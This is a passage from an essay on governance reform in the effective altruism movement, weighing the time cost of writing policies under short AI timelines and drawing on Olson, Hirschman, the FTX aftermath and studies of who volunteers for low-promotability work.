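| Base case, plus eight hours from each team member | 5.50 | 325 | 1.7% | 32 |
| Base case, but a specialist does the work | 0.73 | 325 | 0.2% | 4 |

Without leverage, Levin's weights for the four periods are 15, 25, 20 and 40. Each year before 2029 is worth 7.5 points, so two months are worth 1.25. Each person's work from 2028 through 2036 is worth 7.5 + 25 + 20 = 52.5 points. Multiplying that by 20 people and a 25 per cent chance gives 262.5.

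If nothing that happens after December 2028 matters, only the 22 points for 2028 remain, and 22 × 20 × 0.25 = 110. A six-month delay halves that to 55. The policy would then have to save people time at a rate of 128 hours a year, or about two and a half hours a week, during the second half of 2028.

Eight hours from each of 20 people is 160 hours, half as many as the researcher spends. In the table, she consults them in 2027, before anyone knows whether the team will adopt the policy. If the eight hours were for training in 2028, they would be needed only if the team adopted the policy, and the break-even gain would be about 1.3 per cent. The last row is for a specialist who also takes two months but whose time is worth a fifth as much.

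The answers range from 0.2 to 6.7 per cent, a factor of about 30. If the policy's only effect were to save each person five hours a year, it would raise output by 0.26 per cent, so only the specialist should write it.

The chance of adoption and the size of the team, which the table holds fixed, matter as much as any input it changes. The break-even gain is inversely proportional to each. It is 5.6 per cent at a 5 per cent chance of adoption, and 4.5 per cent for a team of five. If the team would have adopted a similar policy at the start of 2030 anyway, her work changes only 2028 and 2029, which are worth 28 points per person. The policy then has to raise output by 2.6 per cent in those two years to break even.

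Leverage has a limited effect on the break-even gain. Levin triples the weight of the years before 2029, and doubling it instead gives a break-even gain of 0.8 per cent. No multiplier could raise the gain above 3.3 per cent, because 2028 gets the same multiplier as 2027. Forethought's doubts about giving short timelines extra weight apply least to people who can start direct work against an AI takeover immediately, so for a safety researcher the base case is probably closer to the truth than the row without leverage.

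The division of points between 2027 and 2028 has a larger effect. If an hour in 2027 is worth two in 2028, the break-even gain rises from 1.1 to 1.7 per cent in the base case, and from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent if the critical period ends in December 2028.

### When the critical period might end

Given the November forecasts, even the December 2028 row seems to allow too much time. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it did, and the team's work then stopped mattering, a policy that took effect in January 2028 would be worth nothing. A 50 per cent chance of this would double the base case's break-even gain to 2.3 per cent, even if hours in 2027 were no more valuable than before.

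But the period may continue after such AI arrives. Zvi separates the date when AI reaches a capability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks humanity could realistically pass that point in 2027, but probably won't. The point of no return is the better date for this calculation, because a safety team may have a lot to do just after AI starts automating research.

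Naam's evidence for slower progress also counts against an early end. He calculates that AI succeeds four times out of five on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Benchmark trends had suggested tasks more than 30 times as long. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. On this evidence, the researcher shouldn't treat December 2028 as a deadline, but she should give it some weight.

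She should avoid counting the risk of an early end twice. Levin's weights rest on Greenblatt's views, so the base case already allows for some chance of one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, almost double its author's previous estimate, and warns that such guesses are unstable. If her forecast changes, she should redo the weights instead of multiplying the old benefit by a new probability of being too late.

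She has much more control over when the policy starts. If the team adopted it in March 2027, as soon as she finished writing, the break-even gain would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent in the base case, and from 3.3 to 1.8 per cent if the critical period ended in December 2028. The ten-month delay between finishing the policy and using it therefore matters much more if AGI is near, and she should find out what the team would be doing in that time.

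### Upkeep and harm

These figures exclude upkeep. If each person spends half an hour a month filling in forms, that takes six hours a year, or 0.3 per cent of their time. In the base case, the policy must then raise output by 1.4 per cent before upkeep. With the specialist, it must raise output by about 0.5 per cent, more than half of which covers the forms. Having the specialist write the policy therefore makes it more important that the policy takes little time to follow.

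American medical research offers some data on what a stricter rule can cost. In 2011 the federal health department revised its rules on conflicts of interest in research, halving the value at which researchers had to disclose a financial interest from $10,000 to $5,000. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2020) collected figures from institutions that had to comply. Seventy-two of them spent a total of $22.9 million on one-time costs, an average of about $318,000 each, and roughly half of the total went on personnel. The average number of full-time staff handling conflicts of interest rose from 1.9 to 2.7, although ongoing administrative costs fell slightly.

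Researchers disclosed more interests, but the share found to be conflicts fell from 4.5 per cent before to 1.6 per cent in the following year. Twenty institutions carried out 89 retrospective reviews for bias in 2019 and reported no bias. The AAMC concludes that the results did not justify the burden. But its members bear that burden, and they reviewed their own research. A rule that deterred bias would also leave less for reviewers to find. The figures are better evidence against tightening an existing rule than against having one.

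A policy can also reduce output. Several of the medical institutions reported a significant fall in faculty morale, and one said that staff felt treated as if they had done something wrong. The evidence on complaints procedures is more worrying. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) tracked the number of women managers at companies, since harassment causes women to quit, and found that it fell after companies introduced grievance procedures. Surveys indicate that such procedures provoke retaliation, which may be even harder to prevent in a team of 20, where people can often guess who complained.

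The researcher can account for possible harm by averaging over the possible results. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the policy, once adopted, raises output by 2 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it lowers output by 3 per cent. The average gain is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 per cent. The policy would probably raise output, but the average gain is slightly too small to justify two months of her time.

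### Adding a rare disaster

Most of a policy's value might come from preventing one disaster, such as a concealed relationship that ends in a scandal and shuts down the team. She can add the expected value of preventing it to the yearly gain.

Suppose the team has a 2 per cent chance each year of a disaster that closes it, and everyone then takes six months to find equally useful work. If the policy prevents a quarter of such disasters, it adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 per cent to the yearly gain, which is less than a quarter of what the base case requires. For this benefit alone to justify the policy, each disaster would have to lose the whole team about two and a quarter years of work.

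A scandal can also harm people outside the team. If it made 500 of them 1 per cent less productive for a year, the loss would grow by five person-years, equal to a quarter of the team's annual output, and the policy's contribution would rise to almost 0.4 per cent. But she should base her estimate of that harm on a scandal at her own team, not on one the scale of FTX.

The average also doesn't show how rarely the policy would prevent a disaster. There is about a 17 per cent chance of at least one such disaster over nine years. After allowing for the chance that the policy is adopted and the share of disasters it would prevent, her two months of work have only about a 1 per cent chance of preventing one. The work can still be worth doing, but the estimate is very sensitive to the 2 per cent, which is a guess.

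### Options besides yes and no

She could write a much smaller policy. *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (Cheng, 2025) is only a few bullet points long. Moderators tell each other when they have a conflict, and the more serious it is, the more a different moderator takes the lead, although the first can usually still give input. The policy allows for the fact that moderators will often know the people involved. The researcher could adapt something like this in a week, starting from the conflict-of-interest and whistleblowing materials that Wise and colleagues collected in 2023. She could ask for disclosures once a year instead of for every project, as some medical institutions now do.

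Spending a week on a short policy loses about 0.46 points. To make up for that, the policy has to raise output by only 0.14 per cent, or less than three hours per person per year, if it has the same chance of adoption and the same starting date as the full one. The short policy can be the better choice even when the full one would produce a net gain. Suppose the full policy would raise output by 1.5 per cent and the short one by 0.6 per cent. The full policy would gain 4.9 points and lose 3.7, for a net gain of 1.2. The short one would gain about 2.0 and lose 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5, so the researcher would do more good by writing the short policy and spending the other seven weeks on research.

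If she isn't sure how long the work will take, she can set a limit of, say, 80 hours and decide beforehand what she will finish by then. The result should be something the team can use even if she stops there, such as a one-page rule and a named contact. A limit is especially useful while she is still looking for the right reform, because the search alone can take much of two months, as it did for Wise and colleagues.

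The quickest improvement is for her to find out, before writing the policy, whether the team would adopt it. She could take a one-page outline to the director and anyone else who has to approve it, and ask whether they would put it into force, by what date, and what they would remove. Suppose this takes eight hours and gives her a definite answer. She always spends the eight hours, but has only a 25 per cent chance of going on to spend the two months. Her expected loss falls from 3.7 points to 1.0, and the break-even gain falls from 1.1 to 0.3 per cent.

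Real answers are less reliable, because a director may agree to an outline and then lose interest. Suppose the director says yes in 90 per cent of cases where the team would adopt the policy and 20 per cent of cases where it wouldn't. The researcher then goes ahead 37.5 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of about 1.5 points including the test. The expected benefit falls to 292.5 points times the gain, because she sometimes drops a policy that the team would have adopted. The break-even gain is 0.5 per cent, less than half of what it would be without the test.

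She could hand the work to someone like the specialist in the table and spend an afternoon explaining how the team makes decisions and which ties cause trouble. She should also check whether somebody has already started. Wise and colleagues talked to others who were pursuing their own reforms, and offered to compare notes with anyone considering similar work.

She can also decline, and on these numbers she should if the director says no or if she can't think of any decision in the past few years that the policy would have improved. It helps to promptly tell whoever asked her and give the reason, because a colleague who thinks she is working on it may not look for anyone else.

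## Who should do the work, and who bears the cost

A reform may never happen even if it would save a movement far more time than it takes. Suppose one person could write a model complaints procedure in 320 hours, and it would save 20 hours at each of 50 organisations, or 1,000 hours in total. The organisations would gain 680 hours between them, but the one that wrote the procedure would spend 320 hours and save only 20. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to write it.

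### Why shared benefits attract few volunteers

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson rejected the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. He wrote mainly about groups such as unions and farm lobbies, which try to obtain collective goods. Everyone in the group benefits from a collective good, such as a higher wage for a whole trade, whether or not they helped to obtain it. Olson concluded that a rational member of a large group will therefore leave the work to others, even if all the members agree on the goal and how to reach it.

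Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that one member receives. That member gains by paying the entire cost alone only if

F × V > C

For the complaints procedure, V is 1,000 hours and C is 320, so F would have to be more than 32 per cent. Each organisation's share is 2 per cent.

A funder that paid for half the work at all 50 organisations could count 500 of the saved hours as its own, and would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole procedure. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He also noticed that the largest member then bears most of the cost while the smaller ones benefit for free. In effective altruism, the largest member would be the main funder. It can afford the cost, but it would then also choose which reforms happen.

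Without such a member, a large group needs what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise people who don't. These can be wages, praise or exclusion, though praise and exclusion work best where people know each other. A reformer has a selective incentive if her director credits the work at her annual review, but not if she receives only the same better procedure as everyone else.

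One might object that effective altruists are supposed to count other people's benefits, so an impartial researcher would compare 1,000 hours with 320 and start writing. Olson replied that even entirely unselfish people have no reason to contribute if their contribution makes no noticeable difference, like somebody holding back a flood with a pail. This reply fits a petition that needs thousands of signatures, but not a procedure that one person can finish. Olson also thought his theory gave little insight into philanthropic groups. In a footnote he allowed that people working for a utopia might rationally contribute even in a large group, because a tiny share of an infinite benefit can outweigh what they give up. People who work on existential risk often reason similarly.

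That footnote helps to explain why the movement finds volunteers for research more easily than for governance. A small chance of preventing extinction seems worth a career, but the benefits of a complaints procedure are finite and rather dull. Unselfish people can also have good reasons to leave a job undone. Each researcher may correctly believe that someone whose time is worth less than hers should write the procedure. If someone at each of the 50 organisations thinks this, and nobody finds out who the right person is, the procedure doesn't get written.

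### Leaving, speaking up or keeping quiet

Somebody who dislikes how an organisation behaves can leave or complain, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in a 1970 book. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay reconsidering the book, Hirschman (1974) observed that voice usually takes time, effort and perhaps money, while people who kept quiet share in any improvement it wins. He therefore thought that people who seem apathetic often care considerably but expect someone else to make the effort.

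He had originally assumed that exit involved almost no loss, except for people who felt loyal. He corrected this in the essay, noting that a firm that has spent time and money teaching one of a few suppliers to make a specialised part will lose that investment if it switches suppliers.

A safety researcher may believe that her funder's reviewers favour their friends. If only a few funders support her kind of research, leaving is hard, because a new funder would have to learn what she does and she might spend months on applications. Leaving is easier if she is willing to work at a university or an AI company, because she can then continue her direct work outside the movement.

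A funder will learn very little from an unhappy grantee's departure. Hirschman contrasted the detail in people's complaints with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He also described dissatisfied customers who move back and forth between equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. Two funders could exchange unhappy grantees for years without either seeing applications fall.

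If the researcher speaks up, she might spend 30 hours documenting the problem and put her next grant at some risk, while every later applicant would benefit. If she keeps quiet and continues her research, she avoids both and still benefits if somebody else complains. Keeping quiet may also be best for the mission, if 30 hours of her research would achieve more than the complaint. But the funder can't tell whether she is quiet for that reason or because she is content or afraid.

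Making it easier to voice criticism would help. A funder could have a third party ask former grantees a few questions, which might take each grantee ten minutes. A researcher who has already accepted another job has less to lose and can explain her reasons for leaving in a short letter, much as Rebecca Kagan did when she resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures.

Shareholders sometimes choose voice even when exit would be easy. Olson had used them to illustrate his theory, since a person who owns a tiny part of a company gains almost nothing by challenging its managers. Hirschman agreed that dissatisfied investors normally sold their shares. But when campaigners raised pollution and racial discrimination at General Motors and other companies in the early 1970s, universities that owned shares mostly kept them and tried to influence the managers. A book that grew out of discussions at Yale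 recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

Hirschman argued that voice, his term for trying to change an organization rather than leaving it, can become a benefit to the person who uses it. After the United States invaded Cambodia in 1970 and soldiers shot students at Kent State University, many people found protest rewarding in itself, because taking part in a cause was the closest they could get to seeing it succeed. He thought such enthusiasm was sudden and unstable.

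The months after FTX collapsed look rather like this. Members wrote enough about reform to take Julia Wise weeks to read, but few people took on the larger projects on her list. Arguing about the movement's future with others who care about it can be satisfying, while writing a policy on financial reserves usually isn't. Hirschman's theory may therefore explain why members argued so much about reform, and Olson's theory may explain why few of them were willing to draft the policies.

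### What two critics say they paid

Around the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, early-career researchers within the community, published *Democratising Risk*. The paper argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. In a Forum post about the experience, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. By their account, they lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People disagreed with them about whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

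Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of their paper, after more than 20 people had reviewed it. They had picked about half of the reviewers as likely sceptics. They say that reviewers demanded much more evidence from their paper than from work closer to orthodox views, and that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. They also thank many effective altruists who disagreed respectfully and improved the paper.

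Cremer and Kemp report that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing their paper, largely for fear of offending funders. These scholars told them privately that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether this fear was justified.

Several funders responded publicly. MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against the two or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter said whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the movement, was also interested in paying for critiques.

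A sceptical commenter thought the paper met hostility mainly because it was poorly argued and tried to cover too much. The commenter also asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant, whether the threat to funding was real, and whether any of the criticised scholars had retaliated. The post doesn't answer these reasonable questions. The post is good evidence that the two lost relationships and that some senior people feared the funders, but weak evidence that funders punish critics.

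A researcher who expects to lose her grant, even if she is wrong, may say nothing or spend months making a paper harder to attack. The funders' assurances should help, but each person could speak only for his or her own decisions. Rejected applicants also often can't tell whether their criticism affected the outcome.

Many people privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for publishing what they themselves would not have dared to write, and some asked not to be named. In Olson's terms, these people received a collective good and left the two authors to bear the burden of providing it. If ten of them had signed a short public statement of support, the risk to each would probably have been smaller, and the authors could have pointed to allies when they next applied for money. *Doing EA Better* was published anonymously, which protected its writers but prevented them from receiving credit, one of the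 few selective incentives available.

### Staff, volunteers, donors and people who are harmed

Critics choose to start reform work, while staff often have to do it because someone else decided on it. A board can approve a new policy in an hour and leave the operations team with weeks of work. For community health staff, each additional project mainly takes time from other cases.

Wise and Sam Donald worked on the 2023 reform project as employees, so donors to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy paid for their time. Ozzie Gooen, a volunteer, estimated that he was giving about five hours a week for a few months, which would be about 65 hours over three months. Donors can decide whether to keep paying, but a volunteer may feel that he is abandoning his colleagues if he stops halfway.

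When nobody acts on misconduct, the people it harms bear the consequences. An employee whose manager harasses her may lose sleep, pay or her career, and the manager may then harass someone else. Timesheets don't record this harm. An estimate of a reform's benefits should include preventing it, but the person making the estimate may never have met the employee.

Olson ended his book with groups that suffer in silence, such as migrant farm workers, who have urgent interests in common and nobody to represent them. People harmed at different organisations in a movement may find it even harder to organise. Confidentiality protects them, but it can also stop them from finding each other. Unlike a typical member of Olson's large groups, each has a strong personal reason to want change, but may also have the most to lose from asking for it.

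### Who volunteers, and who gets asked

When nobody assigns a task, it may not go to the person who would give up least by doing it. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) studied tasks that everyone wants done but hopes somebody else will do, such as serving on a committee. These tasks help an organisation but do little for the career of whoever does them.

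Some of their evidence comes from a large public university, where the chair of the faculty senate emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee volunteers. Ninety-two per cent ignored the email and only 3.7 per cent volunteered. Women were more likely to volunteer than men (7.0 per cent compared with 2.6 per cent). Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but 37.5 per cent of the senate's committee members.

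Women might simply like committee work more, so Babcock and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which the task was only to click a button. In the first, 150 students played ten rounds in anonymous groups of three. Each group had two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody clicked, all three received $1. If someone did, that person received $1.25 and the others $2 each. Volunteering therefore paid more than if nobody clicked, but less than letting someone else do it.

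If players care only about their own money and all follow the same strategy, each should volunteer about 23 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent of groups should find a volunteer. Among the students, 84 per cent of groups found one, but two thirds of the volunteers waited until the last two seconds. Women volunteered an average of 3.4 times over the ten rounds, and men 2.3 times.

In a second experiment with 117 students, each session contained only men or only women. The difference disappeared, with women and men both volunteering 2.7 times on average. If women had volunteered more in the first experiment because they were more generous or more cautious, they should have done so here too. Babcock and colleagues conclude that beliefs about others mattered more. In mixed groups, both sexes seem to have expected women to volunteer, so men could wait.

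In the third experiment, with 80 students, each group had a fourth member who saw photographs of the other three and asked one of them to volunteer. This person received $2 if anyone volunteered and $1 otherwise, so they had a reason to pick whoever seemed most likely to agree. In mixed groups, a woman had a 39 per cent chance of being asked and a man had a 27 per cent chance. Male and female requesters behaved similarly. People volunteered 65.5 per cent of the time when they were asked, and 14 per cent of the time when someone else in the group was asked.

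The studies together covered 536 students, the 3,271 academics and 212 other participants, but none concerned effective altruism. The university data are the closest match, since a faculty senate committee does something like reform work and the request was real. The laboratory task took no skill and almost no time. It also left the volunteer 25 cents better off than if nobody had acted, whereas whoever writes the model complaints procedure gives up 300 hours. The experiments therefore probably make volunteering look easier than it is for a long reform. However, reform can bring status that clicking a button does not, which makes volunteering for it more attractive.

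Nobody seems to have counted who does reform work in the movement, so these results can't establish that women there do more than their share, but they give an organisation reason to check. The finding about requests probably carries over best. A director will often get a yes if she asks a particular person, whereas writing to all staff will mostly get no reply. But if she asks whoever usually agrees, the same people will keep getting the work, even when a colleague would give up less by doing it.

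The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* recommends assigning such tasks instead of waiting for volunteers, and recognising them in annual performance reviews. A small organisation could assign them using a list of who did the last few and what each person would have to put aside to do the next one.

### Four ways to assign the work

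An organisation that wants a reform can have its researchers do the work in their spare time, give it to a dedicated internal team, or pay an outside specialist. A funder can also make the reform a condition of its grants, and each grantee then has to find someone to do it.

| Who does the work | Cost | Independence | Knowledge of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in spare hours | No bill, but research suffers if the hours weren't really spare | Low, since they rely on the same funders and colleagues | Good on research, often poor on law and employment |
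| Dedicated internal team | Salaries, with little research lost | Low when its own employer or conduct is in question | High |
| Outside specialists | High fees, plus staff time to brief them | Potentially high, depending on who hires them and sees the results | Low at first |
| Grantees, as a condition of funding | Low for the funder, but every grantee must comply | The funder can be firm with grantees but not with itself | Good on grantees' plans, poor on daily conduct |

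At the earlier illustrative values of $250 an hour for a researcher's time and $60 for an operations manager's, the 320-hour complaints procedure would use $80,000 of a researcher's time if she would otherwise have spent all those hours on research. A manager who took twice as long would use $38,400 of hers. If an outside specialist charged $200 an hour, needed 60 extra hours to learn how the organisations work, and took up 20 hours of a researcher's time with questions, the total would be $81,000. That is about the same as for the researcher, but $76,000 of it would be fees and only $5,000 would be researcher time. If MacAskill and Taylor are right that short timelines make skilled people scarcer than money, the specialist is a better choice than the researcher.

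Researchers working in their spare hours are best suited to small reforms on their own teams. They know which friendships and projects cause trouble, and they may need only a few days to write a page of rules. They are poorly placed to investigate a funder or a colleague, because they may need that person's approval for their next grant or paper.

Some people objected to the 2023 project's use of insiders. One commenter pointed out that Wise was central to both the project and the community health team. The team's job already included dealing with problems in the community, and critics blamed it for mistakes in handling sexual misconduct. The commenter doubted that the project would properly consider drastic changes to the team, such as closing it, and worried that whatever had led to the mistakes would also affect the project's recommendations.

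Wise agreed that her project was the wrong one to evaluate her own team, and said that separate investigations were looking into the team's mistakes. She had not wanted the project to belong to a single team, and had spent a few months asking for advice before it began. She said that people and organisations would always be limited by their own interests and viewpoints, and that projects led from outside the major organisations could be valuable. Her own project would look at policies that organisations could adopt, such as a written policy on harassment, which some small ones lacked.

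The commenter accepted that these policies made sense but was not convinced that Wise should lead the part about sexual misconduct. That doubt seems fair for any reform that might reduce her team's role. For a template that helps a five-person charity write its first harassment policy, independence matters much less than knowledge of such charities, which Wise had in depth. An organisation can therefore decide how independent a reform's leader should be by asking whose position the reform might threaten.

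The commenter also complained that outsiders could hardly tell which reform efforts existed, who ran them and what they left out. Another commenter described a pattern in which a group appears to take charge of a task, others hold back, and nothing happens. Gooen was unsure whether the project had discouraged anyone. The risk is real, though, because people who hope somebody else will volunteer are quick to think that somebody has. Any group that takes on a reform can reduce this risk by publishing what it will not cover and the date it will stop.

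Outside specialists have fewer friends to protect, but hiring them doesn't guarantee independence, because the client can still control what others learn from the report. Effective Ventures, for example, paid for the Mintz investigation and has kept its details private. For outsiders to trust the result, someone other than the organisation under investigation should choose the specialist, and all sides should agree at the start on what will be made public.

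A funder's condition is a selective incentive, and it works quickly because an organisation that ignores it loses money. But it can waste time. If 50 grantees each spend 40 hours writing their own complaints procedure, they use 2,000 hours. If the funder pays for a model procedure that takes 320 hours to produce, and each grantee spends eight hours adapting it, the total is 720 hours. A condition is also more likely than a recommendation to produce policies that nobody uses, because a grantee can satisfy the funder with a document alone.

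Grant conditions give a funder more control over everyone else's conduct without constraining its own. This is a serious drawback for people whose main complaint is that a few funders have too much power. A funder could reduce it by requiring each grantee to have a complaints procedure that meets a short public standard, and letting the grantee choose who writes the procedure and who hears the complaints.

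Combining these methods will often work better than relying on one. For the model procedure, a funder could pay a specialist, who would consult a few people from operations and community health and ask researchers only what nobody else knows. The group should be small. Olson cites research on a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14.

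### Who may decide that a complaint can wait

A researcher is entitled to decide that she has better uses for her time than pursuing a complaint about the movement, and somebody else can still take it up. A director who tells her whole staff that AI is too urgent for complaints is deciding for them too, and they suffer from the delay. Work on AI will seem urgent until it is finished, so she could give the same reason every month.

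She should not make this decision about a complaint against herself, a close friend or someone who funds her. Even an honest director will find it easier to believe that the mission comes first when the alternative is an inquiry into her own behaviour. She can check whether she has also postponed things she wanted, such as an office move or a staff retreat. If the retreat went ahead and only the complaint had to wait, lack of time probably wasn't the whole reason for the delay.

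A vote of members isn't a good substitute either. Most members will never need the complaints procedure, and a majority could easily vote to save their own time in a way that hurts a few people whose problems they don't know about.

A trustee with no close ties to either side is a better choice. She should hear from both the person who complained and the person who wants to delay, because only the person who complained can tell her what waiting would involve. A dispute about how a team chooses projects may be able to wait until a paper is finished, but ongoing harassment has to be dealt with right away. Some obligations to the people affected don't depend on how valuable the research is.

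If she allows a delay, she should give the person who complained a reason and a date, and arrange some protection in the meantime, such as a different manager. This might take three or four hours. Without these steps, that person may conclude that nobody is listening and leave quietly, and the organisation will lose the information they had. An organisation too small to have an independent trustee could agree with another organisation to decide each other's requests for delay. This would take little time for either as long as requests were rare.

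## Where this reasoning goes wrong, and where it should not be used

An organisation can have a good reason each month to postpone a reform and still go years without a reform it needed. Most postponed reforms have no date, and it is often unclear whom to ask about them. If a trustee lets a complaint wait until March, the person who made it can at least follow up in March.

### Postponing a reform for good

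A commenter on Wise and colleagues' summary of their 2023 project asked why no major organisation had investigated the links between FTX and effective altruism. Gooen replied that a similar disaster was unlikely to happen soon, so programmes to prevent one "might not be particularly urgent". The commenter worried that people deciding what to do first can always put off important work that isn't urgent, and called this "the slippery slope that leads to never doing it before it's too late". Gooen then clarified that he had been presenting the arguments on the other side, that his own view was somewhere in between, and that he would still like to see the work done.

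Gooen may well have been right about the odds. But by this reasoning, preventing a disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year would never become urgent, because in any given year it is unlikely to happen soon. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such disaster is 18 per cent.

Suppose a reform would prevent expected losses of $100,000 a year. It would take $60,000 worth of staff time in an ordinary month, but $75,000 worth this month because everyone is busy. Waiting a month would save $15,000 and add about $8,300 in expected losses, so the director waits. She is right if next month is an ordinary one. But if every month is busy and she waits a year, she adds $100,000 in expected losses and the reform still takes $75,000 worth of staff time. After the first few months, she should compare doing the reform now with never doing it, rather than with doing it next month.

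The commenter also pointed out that memories fade. This doesn't make a conflict-of-interest policy harder to write in 2028 than in 2027, but an investigation depends on witnesses, and Effective Ventures had replaced both of its boards within two years of the collapse.

Bensinger's *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024) found that about 17 months after FTX failed, nobody had carried out or was planning a general investigation. A commenter guessed that one would take perhaps 100 interviews and a year of one person's work. They thought that nobody considered it their job, and that whoever did it would have to criticise powerful people while seeming to speak for the whole movement. Gooen had similarly explained that neither Open Philanthropy, which had been something of a competitor to FTX's fund, nor the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had received a lot of FTX's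 money, was well placed to investigate. If they are right, low urgency was not the main obstacle, and nobody would have investigated in a quieter year either.

Someone involved in the early response told Bensinger that there had been no investigation partly because people had been exceptionally busy and lawyers had discouraged them from talking about FTX. This person also had the impression, based mostly on information about a year old, that many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought that leaders were also worried about reputation. He also thought that nobody would start an investigation because people expected it to meet such a high standard.

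Some people had considered an investigation and decided against it. In a related discussion, one commenter argued that it would mostly show how rumours about Bankman-Fried had spread, and that rumours are a poor defence against fraud however well they spread. The commenter would have preferred to put the effort into financial controls. Unlike a remark that everyone is busy, this is an argument others can dispute. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* asked leaders who thought the matter closed to make that case explicitly and in public. A director can do the same for a smaller reform by writing two sentences on why she is declining it and what would change her mind. If she can't, or if her reason would have been just as good a year ago, she is probably postponing the reform without having made a decision.

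A bad outcome does not prove that waiting was a mistake. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson acknowledges that his organisation made mistakes, but distinguishes them from reasonable decisions that had serious downsides. He says its new chief executives had so much urgent work that they struggled to find time to communicate publicly. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill writes that he misjudged how long everything would take and wishes he had assumed from the start that "this will all take years". Someone who expects a crisis to end next month will put other things off until then, but would make different arrangements if she expected it to last three years.

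### How much to suspend in an emergency

People often justify putting off reform by calling AI an emergency. Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, thinks the word is somewhat justified. In her essay *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she asks how much of normal life a person should suspend because of one.

The answer depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping as usual. Running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends also borrow from the future, and a person can keep each up for a different length of time.

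Whether someone should sacrifice her general abilities to work on an urgent problem also depends on how well she knows what would solve it. If a homeowner will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage, it may make sense for her to work very long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows that money will solve the problem. Someone without that kind of knowledge should mostly protect her general abilities, even if the problem is enormous and time is short, because they are more likely to help than whatever she would get by sacrificing them.

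Salamon wrote that she would not be too surprised if the period of greatest risk from AI was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She based her conclusion less on the dates than on her belief that people had a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. She wanted people to do the obvious safety work without burning themselves out, and the community to build resources useful in many situations, such as integrity, practice at accomplishing things in groups, and accurate trust in what others say.

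A policy team whose bill comes to a vote in six weeks can cancel a review of its board and catch up afterwards. But if it expects AGI in three years and cancels every review until then, it may go three years without anyone checking how it handles money or complaints. That is a very long time to work for a manager who bullies you, even if it is a short time in which to change a movement's culture.

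Someone who now expects the decisive period to end in 2027 can reasonably suspend more than Salamon advised in 2022, but still has to ask whether they know what to do with the time. The policy team does, because it knows which vote it wants to win. A research group that is trying four approaches because it can't tell which will work has less reason to sacrifice its general abilities, including its members' willingness to tell the director that an approach is failing.

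But reformers often don't know what to do either. Wise and colleagues spent two months looking and found few clear wins. Salamon's second test is therefore a stronger argument for keeping a working complaints procedure than for starting a long project to redesign how a movement governs itself.

Salamon judges whether somebody is responding well to an emergency by what happens to their long-term abilities. Living on stimulants and saying there is no time for exercise or reading textbooks is a bad sign, while becoming more willing to face minor conflicts and drop comfortable rationalisations is a good one. For an organisation, one might check whether the trustees still meet, the accounts are up to date, and staff still know whom to tell about a problem.

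Most of Salamon's examples involve people sacrificing their own sleep or hobbies. A commenter suggested that burnout came from poor working conditions, with high pressure and little power, or from empty promises of support. Salamon replied that she had sometimes heard people use the AI emergency to justify leaving others in poor conditions instead of spending managers' time on improving them. She noted that her model did not cover whether this made sense, because it partly involves trade-offs between people.

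This gap is large because a manager who ignores a bad supervisor gives up something that belongs to her staff, whereas the sleep she skips is her own. Ignoring the problem often doesn't even save time overall. If a badly planned rota wastes an hour a week for each of six people, and the manager saves ten hours by not fixing it, her staff lose more than that within two weeks. In other cases she would save time overall, and then the question is whether she may make someone else bear the loss.

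### Mistakes that reformers make

A reviewer of Salamon's essay wrote that it made him notice he found emergencies attractive because every move in a fire is forced, which leaves no uncertainty or awkwardness. He also noticed that anyone who convinces others that an issue is an emergency can quickly draw a lot of attention to it. Both observations apply equally to people who postpone reform because of AI and people who drop their research in the week after a scandal.

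Anger can lead a reformer to overrate a problem. All ten of the Forum's highest-rated posts of 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of the total votes by weight. Almost any member can have an opinion about the community, but few can judge a technical paper, so the attention a complaint receives is a poor guide to its importance.

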